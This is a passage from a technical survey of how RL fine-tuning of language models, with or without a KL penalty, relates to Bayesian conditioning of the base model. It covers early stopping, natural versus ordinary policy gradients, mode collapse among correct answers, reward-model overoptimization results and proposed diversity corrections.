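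*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit for image generators in which the optimal policy always produces the image with the highest reward. This limit is a Dirac delta, a distribution with all its probability at one point. The derivation assumes that the best image is unique and lies within the reference policy's support. In a continuous space, the reward must also be close to its maximum throughout some region with positive base probability. The number-choosing example has a unique best choice within the support, but its limit is uniform because the reward is high only at an isolated point.

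If the reward is smooth around the best image, p_β concentrates around that image as β goes to zero, and its KL divergence from the base model grows without bound. For text, the divergence levels off at −log π₀(y). If the image reward falls off quadratically from its peak, each halving of β adds about 0.35 nats per dimension once β is small.

### Concentration at customary values of β

Developers who keep a penalty never reach β = 0, so it matters how concentrated the target is at the values of β they use. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that it is often already concentrated at those values, and that a loss of diversity can be the correct solution to the problem the developer set. If two outputs are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one is about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other in the target.

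If the better output is less likely under the base model, β determines which of the two has the higher probability. The two are equally likely in the target when

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β·(log π₀(y₁) − log π₀(y₂))

In one simulation, two good outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and their log probabilities under the base model were about −4.05 and −5.95. By the formula, the switch should happen at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The trained policy switched from the output with the higher base model probability to the one with the higher reward between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

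These pairwise comparisons show how sharply a small β separates two outputs, but not how much probability the best output has overall. Take the 500-token text with a base probability of e⁻²⁵⁵, and suppose that every other text scores exactly 0.1 less. At β = 0.001, the reward advantage multiplies the text's odds by e¹⁰⁰, which raises them to only e⁻¹⁵⁵. Its probability reaches one half only when β falls to about 0.0004. The target can therefore remain varied at a small β if many slightly worse texts together have much more base probability than the best one. With a learned reward model, how concentrated the target is depends on how the base model's probability is distributed across reward levels.

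When rewards are tied, GX-Chen and colleagues use "collapse" in a different sense. They call a target "multimodal" if all high-reward outputs have high probability. The target p* keeps the base model's strong preference for one correct answer, so it is not multimodal by this definition, even though it is no less varied than the base model's own correct answers.

Their remedy raises the reward of good outputs that are rare under the base model. It picks a common good output z as an anchor and sets the reward of each good output y to the anchor's reward plus β·(log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)). All good outputs then have the same probability in the target. In the original five-output example, with output 2 as the anchor and β = 0.001, the reward rises from 1 to about 1.0008 for output 1 and 1.0002 for output 3. These changes move the limit from p* to equal probabilities, so the limit is extremely sensitive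 to small differences in reward. At β = 0 the correction vanishes and the objective is flat again.

Results on real models are mixed. On open-ended chat questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer before GRPO training and 3.96 after, which is well within the margin of error. One version of the remedy raised the average to 4.62. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193 under GRPO, but the same version of the remedy also scored 0.193.

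The collapse was much clearer in a simpler task. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded either answer equally if the format was correct. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two answers. In most of them it was 1, which the base model already favored. Many runs with the modified reward learned to give both answers about equally often. The target distribution explains only part of this result. At the optimum, the ordinary runs would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a strong initial preference could explain a run that gave almost only 1s, but not one that ended up giving 2.

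## Third view: training without a penalty still favours solutions near the base model

Setting β to zero removes the base model from the objective, but training still starts at the base model, each update reweights outputs that the current model produces, and developers stop after a limited number of updates. On this view, these facts favour policies near the base model, as the penalty would. A short run ends at a policy close to the base model, and a long one ends at or near p*. This holds exactly for one idealized update rule, but it is less certain how much carries over to the algorithms developers use.

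### Stopping early as a choice of β

The idealized rule is the multiplicative update. Each step multiplies the probability of every output by the exponential of its reward times a step size η, then renormalizes:

q_{k+1}(y) = q_k(y)·exp(η·r(y)) / Z_k

The rule contains no penalty and no reference model. After T steps from the base model, the exponentials combine into one:

q_T(y) is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(ηT·r(y))

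This is the tilted distribution with β = 1/(ηT), so stopping after T steps gives exactly the policy that would be optimal under a penalty of that size. In the five-output example with η = 0.1, ten steps correspond to β = 1 and a success rate of 73 percent, and fifty steps to β = 0.2 and 99.3 percent. The correct outputs keep their base-model proportions throughout. All the policies in the triangle are optimal at β = 0, but this rule, started from the base model, approaches only p* as training continues.

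Each step is equivalent to one of the training rounds described earlier, with the latest policy as the reference model and a penalty of 1/η. Optimization theorists call this mirror ascent, or mirror descent when minimizing.

Common variations can change how fast the policy moves along the path, but not the path itself. If the step size varies, 1/β is the sum of the step sizes. Subtracting the average reward has no effect, because the normalization cancels it. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, gives each prompt its own step size, so prompts have different effective values of β when training stops.

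For a binary reward, the earlier formula for 1/β also gives the number of steps needed to reach a chosen success rate, since T = 1/(ηβ). With η = 0.1, reaching a 90 percent success rate takes 22 steps from a base success rate of 0.5, 44 steps from 0.1 and 68 steps from 0.01. Even a prompt that the base model solves once in a billion attempts needs only 229 steps. These figures assume that each update covers every possible output. Real training updates only on sampled outputs, so it would almost certainly never sample a correct output for the one-in-a-billion prompt.

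A developer can also combine a penalty with a limited number of steps. If the multiplicative rule maximizes J, with its penalty β, the policy after T steps is still a tilted distribution, but with the reward multiplied by

(1 − (1 − ηβ)^T) / β

This factor is the effective strength of the evidence, and it equals 1/β once training reaches the penalized optimum. The table gives its value for η = 0.1.

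| Penalty β in the objective | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Unlimited steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 9.95 | 95 | 1,000 |
| 0.04 | 0.98 | 8.3 | 24.5 | 25 |

With a penalty of 0.04, the policy has nearly settled after 1,000 steps. With a penalty of 0.001, it is almost where it would have been with no penalty, and the stopping time determines how far it has moved. The step size is only illustrative, but the comparison suggests why a very small penalty and no penalty can give similar results in a run of ordinary length.

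### Which optimum the exact updates reach

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves a corresponding result for tasks that involve many decisions. It studies the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by the change in the policy's probabilities, whereas an ordinary gradient measures it by the change in the parameters. If the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for every action in every state, natural gradient steps are multiplicative updates in which the reward is replaced by the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

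The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely small steps, in which a continuous training time t replaces ηT. At every time t, the policy is the exact maximizer of

R(π) − (1/t)·D(π, π₀)

where R is the expected reward without any penalty, and D is the KL divergence from the starting policy, averaged over the states that π visits. For a single prompt the proof is short. Under the natural gradient, the log probability of each output changes at the rate

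d/dt log q_t(y) = r(y) − E_{q_t}[r]

The second term is the same for every output, so integrating from 0 to t gives log π₀(y) + t·r(y) minus a quantity that doesn't depend on y. The result is the logarithm of the tilted distribution at β = 1/t.

If several policies are optimal, the process converges to the one with the smallest D from the starting policy. For a single prompt with a binary reward, this limit is p*. If the starting policy is uniform, the limit is the optimal policy with the highest entropy. Müller and Cayci show that the shortfall in reward shrinks like e^(−Δt), apart from slower-changing factors, where Δ is how much worse the best suboptimal action is than an optimal one. With a single decision and rewards of 1 and 0, Δ is 1, so the factor is e^(−t), which matches the e^(−1/β) in the formulas for p_β when t = 1/β.

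The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, a starting policy that gives every action nonzero probability, exact knowledge of the advantages, and continuous time. When the whole output is a single choice, the rewards are fixed and finite steps follow the continuous-time path exactly. In a task with several decisions, the advantages change as the policy changes, so finite steps need not follow that path. Among the earlier results for finite steps that Müller and Cayci review, one bounds the distance from the maximum-entropy optimum without identifying the limit, and another identifies the limit but relies on an explicit penalty that decays during training.

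A language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each output, and developers normally train it with ordinary gradients, which don't keep the probability ratios between correct outputs fixed. The theorem therefore shows that an unpenalized process can perform Bayesian updating, but not that PPO or GRPO does.

### Early stopping with a learned reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was an early study that directly compared a KL penalty with early stopping when a model trains against an imperfect estimate of human preferences. Because human labels are expensive, the experiment replaced human labelers with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. The researchers used its judgments to train smaller proxy reward models, trained language models with PPO to maximize a proxy's score, and tracked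 the gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, it followed the curve

gold score = d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so the best policy is the one at that distance. A developer can get there by stopping the run in time, or by choosing a penalty that makes the run settle there.

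Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in one set of runs and found that it made the gold score level off earlier but did not change the score at any given KL divergence from the starting model. They therefore compared its effect to early stopping and left it out of their other experiments. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also note that PPO already discourages large departures from a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the starting model.

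Multiplicative updates would also produce two other patterns seen in the runs. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and the proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. If rewards under the starting model are normally distributed with variance V, T multiplicative updates raise the average reward by ηTV and the KL divergence to (ηT)²V/2 nats, so the gain in reward is √(2V·KL). Korbak and colleagues had acknowledged that the Bayesian account did not explain the square-root pattern, but it follows from the tilt when rewards are normally distributed. This match is weak evidence that PPO follows the tilted path, because the KL divergence grows quadratically at first along almost any smooth path away from the starting model.

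The proxy scores are evidence that unpenalized PPO did not exactly follow the tilted distributions for the proxy reward. Adding a penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence. This could not have happened if PPO had already been following those distributions, because each has the highest average reward of any policy at its KL divergence. The runs with a penalty therefore came closer to the posterior defined by the proxy, but their gold scores did not measurably improve.

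Gao and colleagues treat penalized and unpenalized training as equivalent in their setting, so they apply Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account to their own runs. The equivalence holds for the gold score, but two policies can have the same average score and still distribute their probability very differently. It therefore doesn't follow that an unpenalized run stopped early is a posterior.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists among its open problems whether reinforcement learning from human feedback amounts to conditioning the base model. It suggests checking whether, for anything the trained model can do, some prompt makes the base model do the same. This would test behaviour more directly than an average score would, although such a prompt might exist even if training had changed the relative probabilities of outputs.

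*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall, fitted by the same formula, in methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still described the experiment by Gao and colleagues as its closest empirical precedent. A penalty and early stopping both limit the distance from the base model, so we can't tell from this curve whether a penalty does more than early stopping.

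### Policy gradient as repeated filtering

Shenfeld and colleagues argue most directly that ordinary on-policy training approaches p*. Their principle, RL's Razor, is that among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours those closest to the original model in KL divergence. They start from their result that keeping only the model outputs that a binary checker accepts gives the closest policy that is always correct.

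They then connect filtering to the policy gradient. For a binary reward, the gradient of the expected reward at the current policy is

∇E_π[r] = μ·E_{y~q}[∇log π(y)]

where μ is the current success rate and q is the current policy restricted to correct outputs. The average on the right is the gradient for imitating samples from q. A policy gradient step is thus a step toward imitating the model's own correct answers, and incorrect answers lose probability because the probabilities must add up to 1.

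The theorem replaces each of these steps with a complete round of filtering and imitation:

1. Filter the current policy π_t, which gives q_t, the closest policy that is always correct.
2. Set π_{t+1} to the policy that minimizes KL(q_t‖π) among those the model can represent.

According to the theorem, repeating these rounds leads to the policy closest to π₀ among all representable policies that are always correct. If the model can represent every distribution, one round is enough, because filtering the base model gives p* and perfect imitation reproduces it.

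The proof assumes that the representable policies form an exponential family, in which log probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing term. It also assumes that at least one representable policy is always correct and that every policy in the family gives every output nonzero probability. Read literally, these last two assumptions conflict whenever an incorrect output exists, because a policy that is always correct gives that output zero probability. The conflict disappears if the limits of the family count as members.

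A more serious problem is that the theorem's condition on imitation errors is too weak. The theorem is supposed to guarantee that training still converges to the closest policy if the errors across all rounds add up to a finite total. In the five-output example, suppose the first round should produce p* but instead produces outputs 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, an error KL(q₀‖π₁) of only 0.048 nats. All outputs are now correct, so filtering changes nothing, and every later round can imitate perfectly. The total error is then finite, but training ends at the even split instead of p*.

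The direction of the errors therefore matters as well as their size. A multiplicative update with a small η is a very incomplete form of imitation, but it still leads to p* because it treats all correct outputs alike. An update that favours some correct outputs over others can end elsewhere in the triangle, and filtering can't correct this because the checker accepts all of those outputs.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not in general form an exponential family, which may prevent exact convergence. They present the theorem as an explanation of a tendency in practical algorithms. The tendency is plausible even without the theorem, because training a model only on its own samples does not directly reinforce outputs it never samples.

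### How far trained models moved

To test this tendency, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They compared reinforcement learning, using a version of GRPO with a binary reward and no KL penalty, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of answers. These answers came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. The team trained dozens of models with different hyperparameters, then measured how much each had learned and how well it still did on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered areas such as general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

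With reinforcement learning, scores on the older benchmarks stayed nearly constant as accuracy on the new task rose. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but lost earlier abilities, most sharply in mathematics. The same difference appeared in a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model trained to pick up a can and tested on opening and closing drawers.

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain this. It trains on the model's own outputs, and it usually also learns from incorrect ones. To separate these, the researchers compared four objectives on the chemistry task:

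| Objective | Source of the outputs | Uses incorrect outputs? | KL divergence at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes | Smaller |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | Current model | No | Smaller |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Other models | No | Larger |
| SimPO, which compares correct and incorrect answers | Other models | Yes | Larger |

Models also forgot less when trained with the two objectives that used their own outputs. This supports the link between on-policy training and closeness to the base model, and counts against a rival explanation, that models forget less because they learn from mistakes.

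The researchers examined the link between distance and forgetting in a much smaller setting, ParityMNIST. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for an image of a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The researchers first trained the network on this task and on classifying images of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Across roughly 500 runs per training method, including checkpoints partway through, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58 percent for the best measure of change in the network's parameters. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71 percent.

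The figure of 0.96 is for KL(π₀‖π), but the theorem and the usual penalty both use KL(π‖π₀), which predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. The difference matters in principle because KL(π₀‖π) is infinite for any policy, including p*, that gives zero probability to an error the base model sometimes makes.

If forgetting depends on distance from the base model, an explicit KL penalty should also reduce forgetting. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tested PPO with penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and found that larger penalties partly prevented forgetting. Averaging the parameters of the models from before and after training gave a much better trade-off between alignment and forgetting than the penalty did.

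These experiments show that on-policy training ends closer to the base model than imitation of outside answers does, but not that it ends at p*. The size of the difference also depends on which outside answers are imitated. In ParityMNIST, the base network was trained on labels spread uniformly over the five correct digits. One supervised run then trained it to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. If the base network had learned the uniform distribution exactly, this target was log 5, or 1.61 nats, away from it, while p* was at distance zero.

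A trained model can also lose most of the base model's correct solutions while its divergence from the base model stays small. Suppose it keeps only one family of correct solutions, which made up a tenth of the base model's correct answers, and preserves the proportions within that family. Its divergence is then only log 10, or 2.3 nats, more than that of p*. This difference would be easy to miss in long texts, where the total divergence can reach tens or hundreds of nats.

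In ParityMNIST, the researchers could calculate p* for every image, so they could compare reinforcement learning with it directly. They drew labels from p* and trained a network on them by ordinary supervised learning. This network forgot less than the ones trained with reinforcement learning and had the best trade-off of any method they tried. In another test, a network trained to imitate a reinforcement-learning model's outputs matched that model's trade-off, so the trade-off evidently depended on the learned distribution and not on the training algorithm. Reinforcement learning had therefore probably not reached the closest correct policy, even though the researchers had designed the task so that runs could converge. A plausible reason is that its updates moved probability between equally correct labels.

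## Fourth view: ordinary gradient steps favour outputs that were already likely

The third view depends on an update rule that preserves the odds between correct outputs, but developers train with ordinary policy gradients, which follow a different rule. The fourth view holds that this difference is enough to invalidate the Bayesian reading, because each ordinary gradient step favours whichever correct output is already more likely.

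Comparing two correct outputs is enough to test this. In the five-output example, output 2 is 2.2 times as likely as output 1 under the base model. Both are correct, so conditioning keeps that ratio. If training changes it, the trained policy isn't the posterior at any β.

### The exact gradient

Suppose the policy stores one adjustable number, a logit z_i, for each output, and the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities:

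π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

With a binary reward and no penalty, the objective J is the success rate. Raising z_i slightly raises π_i and lowers all the other probabilities in proportion. The effect on the success rate is

∂J/∂z_i = π_i·(r_i − J)

The term in brackets is the output's advantage. Gradient ascent in very small steps moves each logit at this rate. Because log(π_i/π_j) equals z_i − z_j, the log odds of two correct outputs change at the rate

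d/dt log(π_i/π_j) = (π_i − π_j)·(1 − J)

This is positive whenever output i is the more likely of the two. In the example, output 2 gains on output 1 at an initial rate of (0.22 − 0.10) × 0.5 = 0.06. Under the multiplicative update the rate is zero, because both outputs have the same reward. The updates differ because the ordinary gradient contains a factor π_i, which the natural gradient divides out. This factor gives a common output a larger step than a rare one with the same reward.

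The odds between incorrect outputs i and j also change, at the rate −(π_i − π_j)·J. The more likely error loses probability relative to the less likely one, so errors become more evenly spread. The posterior instead preserves the proportions among incorrect outputs, as it does among correct ones.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for any reward, the log odds change at the rate π_i·a_i − π_j·a_j, where a is the advantage. The odds can therefore shift toward a more common output even when the other output is better. If output 1 has a reward of 1.1 instead of 1, its logit initially rises at a rate of 0.059, while the logit of the more common output 2 rises at 0.108. The proof assumes gradient ascent on separate logits, although the abstract presents collapse as independent of the optimization algorithm. The multiplicative update maximizes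 the same expected reward but keeps the odds between equally good outputs fixed.

### Why the gap keeps growing

The factor 1 − J slows the drift as the policy improves. If the error rate fell exponentially, as it does under the multiplicative update, the total drift would be finite. Under the ordinary gradient it falls much more slowly. The success rate grows at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient:

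dJ/dt = (1 − J)²·Σ_correct π² + J²·Σ_incorrect π²

Neither term can exceed (1 − J)², so the error rate can't fall faster than 2(1 − J)². It follows that

1 − J(t) ≥ 1 / (2t + 1/(1 − J(0)))

The error rate therefore falls no faster than about 1/t, so its integral over time grows without limit. Meanwhile, the gap between the most likely correct output and any other keeps widening. The log odds between them also grow without limit, so the probability of the most likely correct output approaches 1 unless another correct output is exactly tied with it.

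We can calculate the whole path for the example. The quantity exp(−z_i) falls at the same rate for every correct output. If the logits start at log π₀, exp(−z_i) starts at 10 for output 1, 4.55 for output 2 and 5.56 for output 3. The value for output 2 approaches zero first, which sends its logit to infinity, while the values for outputs 1 and 3 are still near 5.45 and 1.01. The table shows how the policy divides its correct answers among the three outputs along this path.

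| Success rate | Training time t | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Odds of output 2 to output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (base model) | 0 | 20% | 44% | 36% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 15 | 11% | 57% | 32% | 5.1 |
| 99% | about 100 | 4% | 79% | 17% | 20 |
| 99.9% | about 790 | 1% | 94% | 5% | 95 |
| Limit | no limit | 0 | 100% | 0 | no limit |

The multiplicative update reaches 99.9 percent success at t = 6.9, when the shares are still 20, 44 and 36 percent. Both rules start at the base model and reach full success, but the ordinary gradient ends 1.514 nats from the base model and the multiplicative update ends 0.693 nats from it.

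Stopping early limits the damage but doesn't remove it. At 90 percent success, the odds have already more than doubled. Output 1 has a probability of 0.10, the same as before training, but its probability under the posterior with that success rate would be 0.18.

### Group normalization and small penalties

For a single prompt, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes the length of the expected step but not its direction. In a group with a given number of correct answers, all correct answers share one positive advantage, all incorrect answers share one negative advantage, and the advantages sum to zero. The expected update therefore points in the direction of the average gradient for correct answers minus the average gradient for incorrect ones, as does the exact gradient of J.

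The policy thus follows the path in the table at a different speed. Across a batch, normalization changes each prompt's weight, which can alter the direction of the combined update when prompts share parameters, but it doesn't remove the preference for common answers within a prompt.

An explicit KL penalty opposes the drift, since the penalized optimum has the base model's odds. Whether it is strong enough to reverse the drift immediately depends on β and on how far training has gone. Suppose a developer switches on a penalty when the unpenalized policy in the table reaches 99 percent success. To start moving outputs 1 and 2 back toward their original odds, β must exceed about 0.02. At 99.9 percent success, about 0.005 is enough. With β at 0.001, the odds would keep moving away from the posterior's for some time in either case before turning back.

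### Why repeated filtering doesn't restore the odds

The theorem behind RL's Razor, in which repeated filtering and imitation lead to the closest policy that is always correct, assumes that each round of imitation runs to completion. A policy gradient step performs only the first small part of a round, and in a softmax policy that part shifts the odds among correct outputs toward those that were already likely. This is why the derivation seems to conflict with the theorem.

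Imitating a fixed target q moves each logit at the rate q_i − π_i. If the target is the filtered base model, p*, output 2's probability exceeds output 1's by 0.24 in the target but by only 0.12 in the initial policy. The log odds of output 2 over output 1 therefore rise at first, at a rate of 0.12. If imitation continues, they later fall until output 2 is 2.2 times as likely as output 1, as in the target.

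Policy gradient training never reaches that second phase. After each step it draws new samples from the updated policy, so the new target has the distorted odds. The next step distorts them further, and no later step uses the base model.

### From whole outputs to tokens

A language model doesn't store a logit for each possible answer. If it did, the equation would predict almost no drift between individual long texts and almost no learning, because each logit's step is proportional to its text's probability, which is tiny.

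The equation is more informative about choices that a model makes often, such as the first step of a solution. Suppose the model reaches a certain point in a text with probability ρ, and two possible next tokens, a and b, both lead to a correct answer with probability v. If V is the average chance of success at that point, and the model has separate logits for each context, then

d/dt log(π_a/π_b) = ρ·(π_a − π_b)·(v − V)

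The more likely token gains as long as both tokens are better than average. One token can begin a whole family of solutions, so this drift can shift probability between approaches to a problem. Real models also share parameters between contexts, which could weaken or strengthen the effect. The derivation therefore identifies a pressure present in ordinary training, but it can't predict the size of the effect in a large model.

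### A test with three correct tokens

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive nearly the same formula for GRPO. If K is the number of samples per update, η the step size and A⁺ the advantage of a correct answer, the expected change in the log odds is

η·A⁺·K·(π_i − π_j)

A⁺ shrinks as the success rate rises, so the drift slows late in training, although the total drift is still unbounded. The odds diverge faster and faster in the proof because the proof treats A⁺ as a constant.

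They trained a softmax policy over 20 tokens, three of them correct, for 300 steps with no KL penalty. They ran three sets of starting odds with five random seeds each. They measured how evenly the policy spread probability across the correct tokens using entropy, as a share of its maximum. The table also gives the entropy that conditioning would have preserved, calculated from the starting odds.

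| Starting odds of the correct tokens | Entropy under conditioning | Entropy after GRPO | Winning token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | 87% | about 16% | The likeliest, in all five runs |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | 99% | about 32% | The likeliest, in all five runs |

The total probability of correct tokens stayed high, so the policies succeeded at the task while losing the base odds. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the experimenters could see every probability and no shared parameters were involved. For the same reason, we can't infer from it how quickly a language model would lose its odds.

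In a third set of runs, the three correct tokens started with equal probabilities. All five runs still collapsed onto a single token, which was the first token in three runs and each of the others in one. The exact gradient gives none of the three an advantage when they start equal, so random sampling must have broken the tie.

### What finite samples add

Training estimates each gradient from a limited number of outputs. A group of K samples includes an output of probability π at least once with probability

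1 − (1 − π)^K

In the five-output example, a group of eight misses output 1 in 43 percent of cases and output 2 in only 14 percent. A correct output that the group misses gets no reinforcement, so its probability falls relative to the correct outputs in the group. This happens even if the update would preserve the odds between correct outputs given complete information.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, call this selection bias. In their model of training, a developer draws N samples from the base model and gives each correct output among them a reward of 1. All other outputs, including unsampled correct ones, keep a reward of 0. The policy then moves to the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective for these estimated rewards. Correct outputs that the base model produces more often are more likely to be sampled,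 and therefore more likely to gain probability.

The problem gets worse as β shrinks. Sampling one correct output but not another multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. The update treats an output's absence from the sample as evidence that the output is wrong, and when the penalty is weak, as nearly conclusive evidence.

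Gai and colleagues also describe a second effect, reinforcement bias. If the developer knows every correct output, the increase in each one's probability is proportional to its base probability:

p_β(y) − π₀(y) = π₀(y)·(e^(1/β)/Z − 1)

They argue that this sharpens the distribution further, but the term in brackets is the same for all correct outputs, so their odds don't change. At β = 1, output 2 in the example gains 0.102 and output 1 gains 0.046, a ratio of 2.2 to 1, which matches their odds. Conditioning also raises the probability of each correct output in proportion to its starting value. In this model of training, only selection bias makes the odds between correct outputs depart from the posterior.

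They also conclude that stronger penalties on common errors flatten the distribution of errors, but the optimum they derive again preserves the odds between errors. The ordinary gradient would flatten that distribution, for the separate reason given above.

Sampling can destroy the odds even if it favours no output on average. Suppose each training round draws ten correct outputs from the current policy and the model then imitates their frequencies perfectly. If training starts from the base model in the example, the expected frequencies are exactly those of p*. But output 1 has an 11 percent chance of not being drawn in the first round, and an output that isn't drawn in one round can't return in a later one. On average, the chance that two random draws differ falls by a tenth per round, and eventually only one output remains.

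Output 1 survives in 20 percent of such runs, output 2 in 44 percent and output 3 in 36 percent. The average over many runs is therefore p*, even though each run ends with a collapsed policy. Biologists call this process genetic drift. It could also explain why a model rewarded equally for picking 1 or 2 sometimes settled on the number it was initially less likely to pick. Larger samples slow the process, since the expected fraction of diversity lost per round is one divided by the number of correct draws.

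### Drift after training reaches full accuracy

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove that this kind of drift continues after a policy has stopped making mistakes. They represent planning as finding a path through a network of nodes, where several paths may be correct. Their theory assumes that the model's choice of the next node depends only on the current node and the destination.

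For a policy that no longer chooses invalid nodes, they measure the KL divergence from an even split over the valid next nodes to the policy's split. Without a KL penalty, the expected divergence never falls from one update to the next. The policy already has full reward, so the exact gradient is zero and any change comes from sampling. These random updates leave each logit unchanged on average, but the divergence is a convex function of the logits, so random movement raises it on average.

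This result depends on rewarding every correct path with 1 and subtracting no average. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a group of only correct answers produces no update. Once a GRPO policy is always correct, this form of drift stops. Before then, most groups on a hard prompt contain both right and wrong answers, and sampling still changes the odds.

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer on a random network of 100 nodes. Without a penalty, it reached and maintained full accuracy on the training pairs, but the number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until the model produced only one path per pair. As this variety disappeared, further training reduced accuracy on new pairs.

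With a KL penalty, the model kept more paths but had lower training accuracy. The theory explains both results. At a stable point with penalty λ, the probability of a next node is either zero or proportional to its base probability times exp(p/λ), where p is the probability that the step belongs to a valid path. This is the tilted distribution applied to each step, so it keeps the base odds between steps with the same p.

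### Corrections that aim at an even split

If ordinary training moves a model away from the posterior, a developer might want a correction that restores the base model's odds among correct answers. Most proposed corrections are instead meant to make correct answers equally likely, because their developers want variety.

Lochab and colleagues add a term to the objective that penalizes uneven shares among correct answers. For a success rate J and shares q_i = π_i/J, exact gradient ascent on their objective changes the log odds of two correct outputs at the rate

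(q_i − q_j)·(1 − τ − J)

where τ is the weight of the new term. The likelier output gains until the success rate reaches 1 − τ and loses ground after that. With τ = 0.2, the reversal comes at 80 percent. In practice, the method takes the total advantage that GRPO gives to correct answers and assigns a larger part of it to the rarer ones.

They compared the two methods on five mathematics benchmarks, again with β = 0. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved in one attempt, and pass@64 is the share solved at least once in 64 attempts. The table gives averages over the benchmarks.

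| Model | GRPO, pass@1 | Modified, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@64 | Modified, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

The share of mathematical expressions unique to one correct solution also rose, from 0.182 to 0.215. These results suggest that GRPO concentrates on fewer solutions than the model could produce, because changing only how training divides credit among correct answers recovers some of them. The evidence is indirect, though, and individual benchmarks are small. The largest gain, 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME competition, is four problems out of 30.

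*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing rewards by current probabilities. The log odds of two equally rewarded outcomes i and j then change at the rate −(π_i − π_j)·R, where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes, so the likelier outcome always becomes less likely relative to the other. The natural gradient instead divides the whole step π_i·a_i by the probability, which leaves equal steps for equal rewards and so preserves the odds.

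The same paper tested its correction on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles whose valid answers can all be listed. The researchers trained Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter model, and measured what share of the valid answers it could produce. With the correction, the share rose from 16 to 44 percent for puzzles about cause and effect, from 32 to 90 percent for reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10 to 61 percent for logical expressions. All the runs included a KL penalty, so the penalty alone had not ensured wide coverage.

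The method estimates an outcome's probability from how often it appears in a group. This works for puzzles with a short list of answers, but long pieces of reasoning almost never repeat word for word, so each would appear once and receive the same correction. To apply the method to them, a developer would first have to decide which texts count as the same solution.

Gai and colleagues subtract a multiple of the log probability from the advantage of each correct answer, which gives rare ones a larger bonus. For incorrect answers they add a similar term instead, to discourage rare errors more strongly. In the version of their theory that uses base model probabilities, the odds between two correct outputs at the optimum are the base odds raised to the power

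1 − γ/β

where γ is the size of the bonus. At γ = 0 these are the posterior's odds, and at γ = β all correct outputs are equally likely. If γ exceeds β, the order reverses and the rarest correct output becomes the likeliest. A fixed bonus therefore has a completely different effect as β goes to zero. For training, they replace the base probabilities with those of the policy that produced the current batch, which they found more stable.

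Across several models and mathematics benchmarks, the modified method raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points over GRPO. In one comparison that also included the base model, GRPO scored 9.5 points higher than the base model with one attempt per problem but 3.8 points lower with 8,192. We would expect this if training had made some rare correct solutions even rarer. The modified method still scored 1.6 points higher than the base model at 8,192 attempts.

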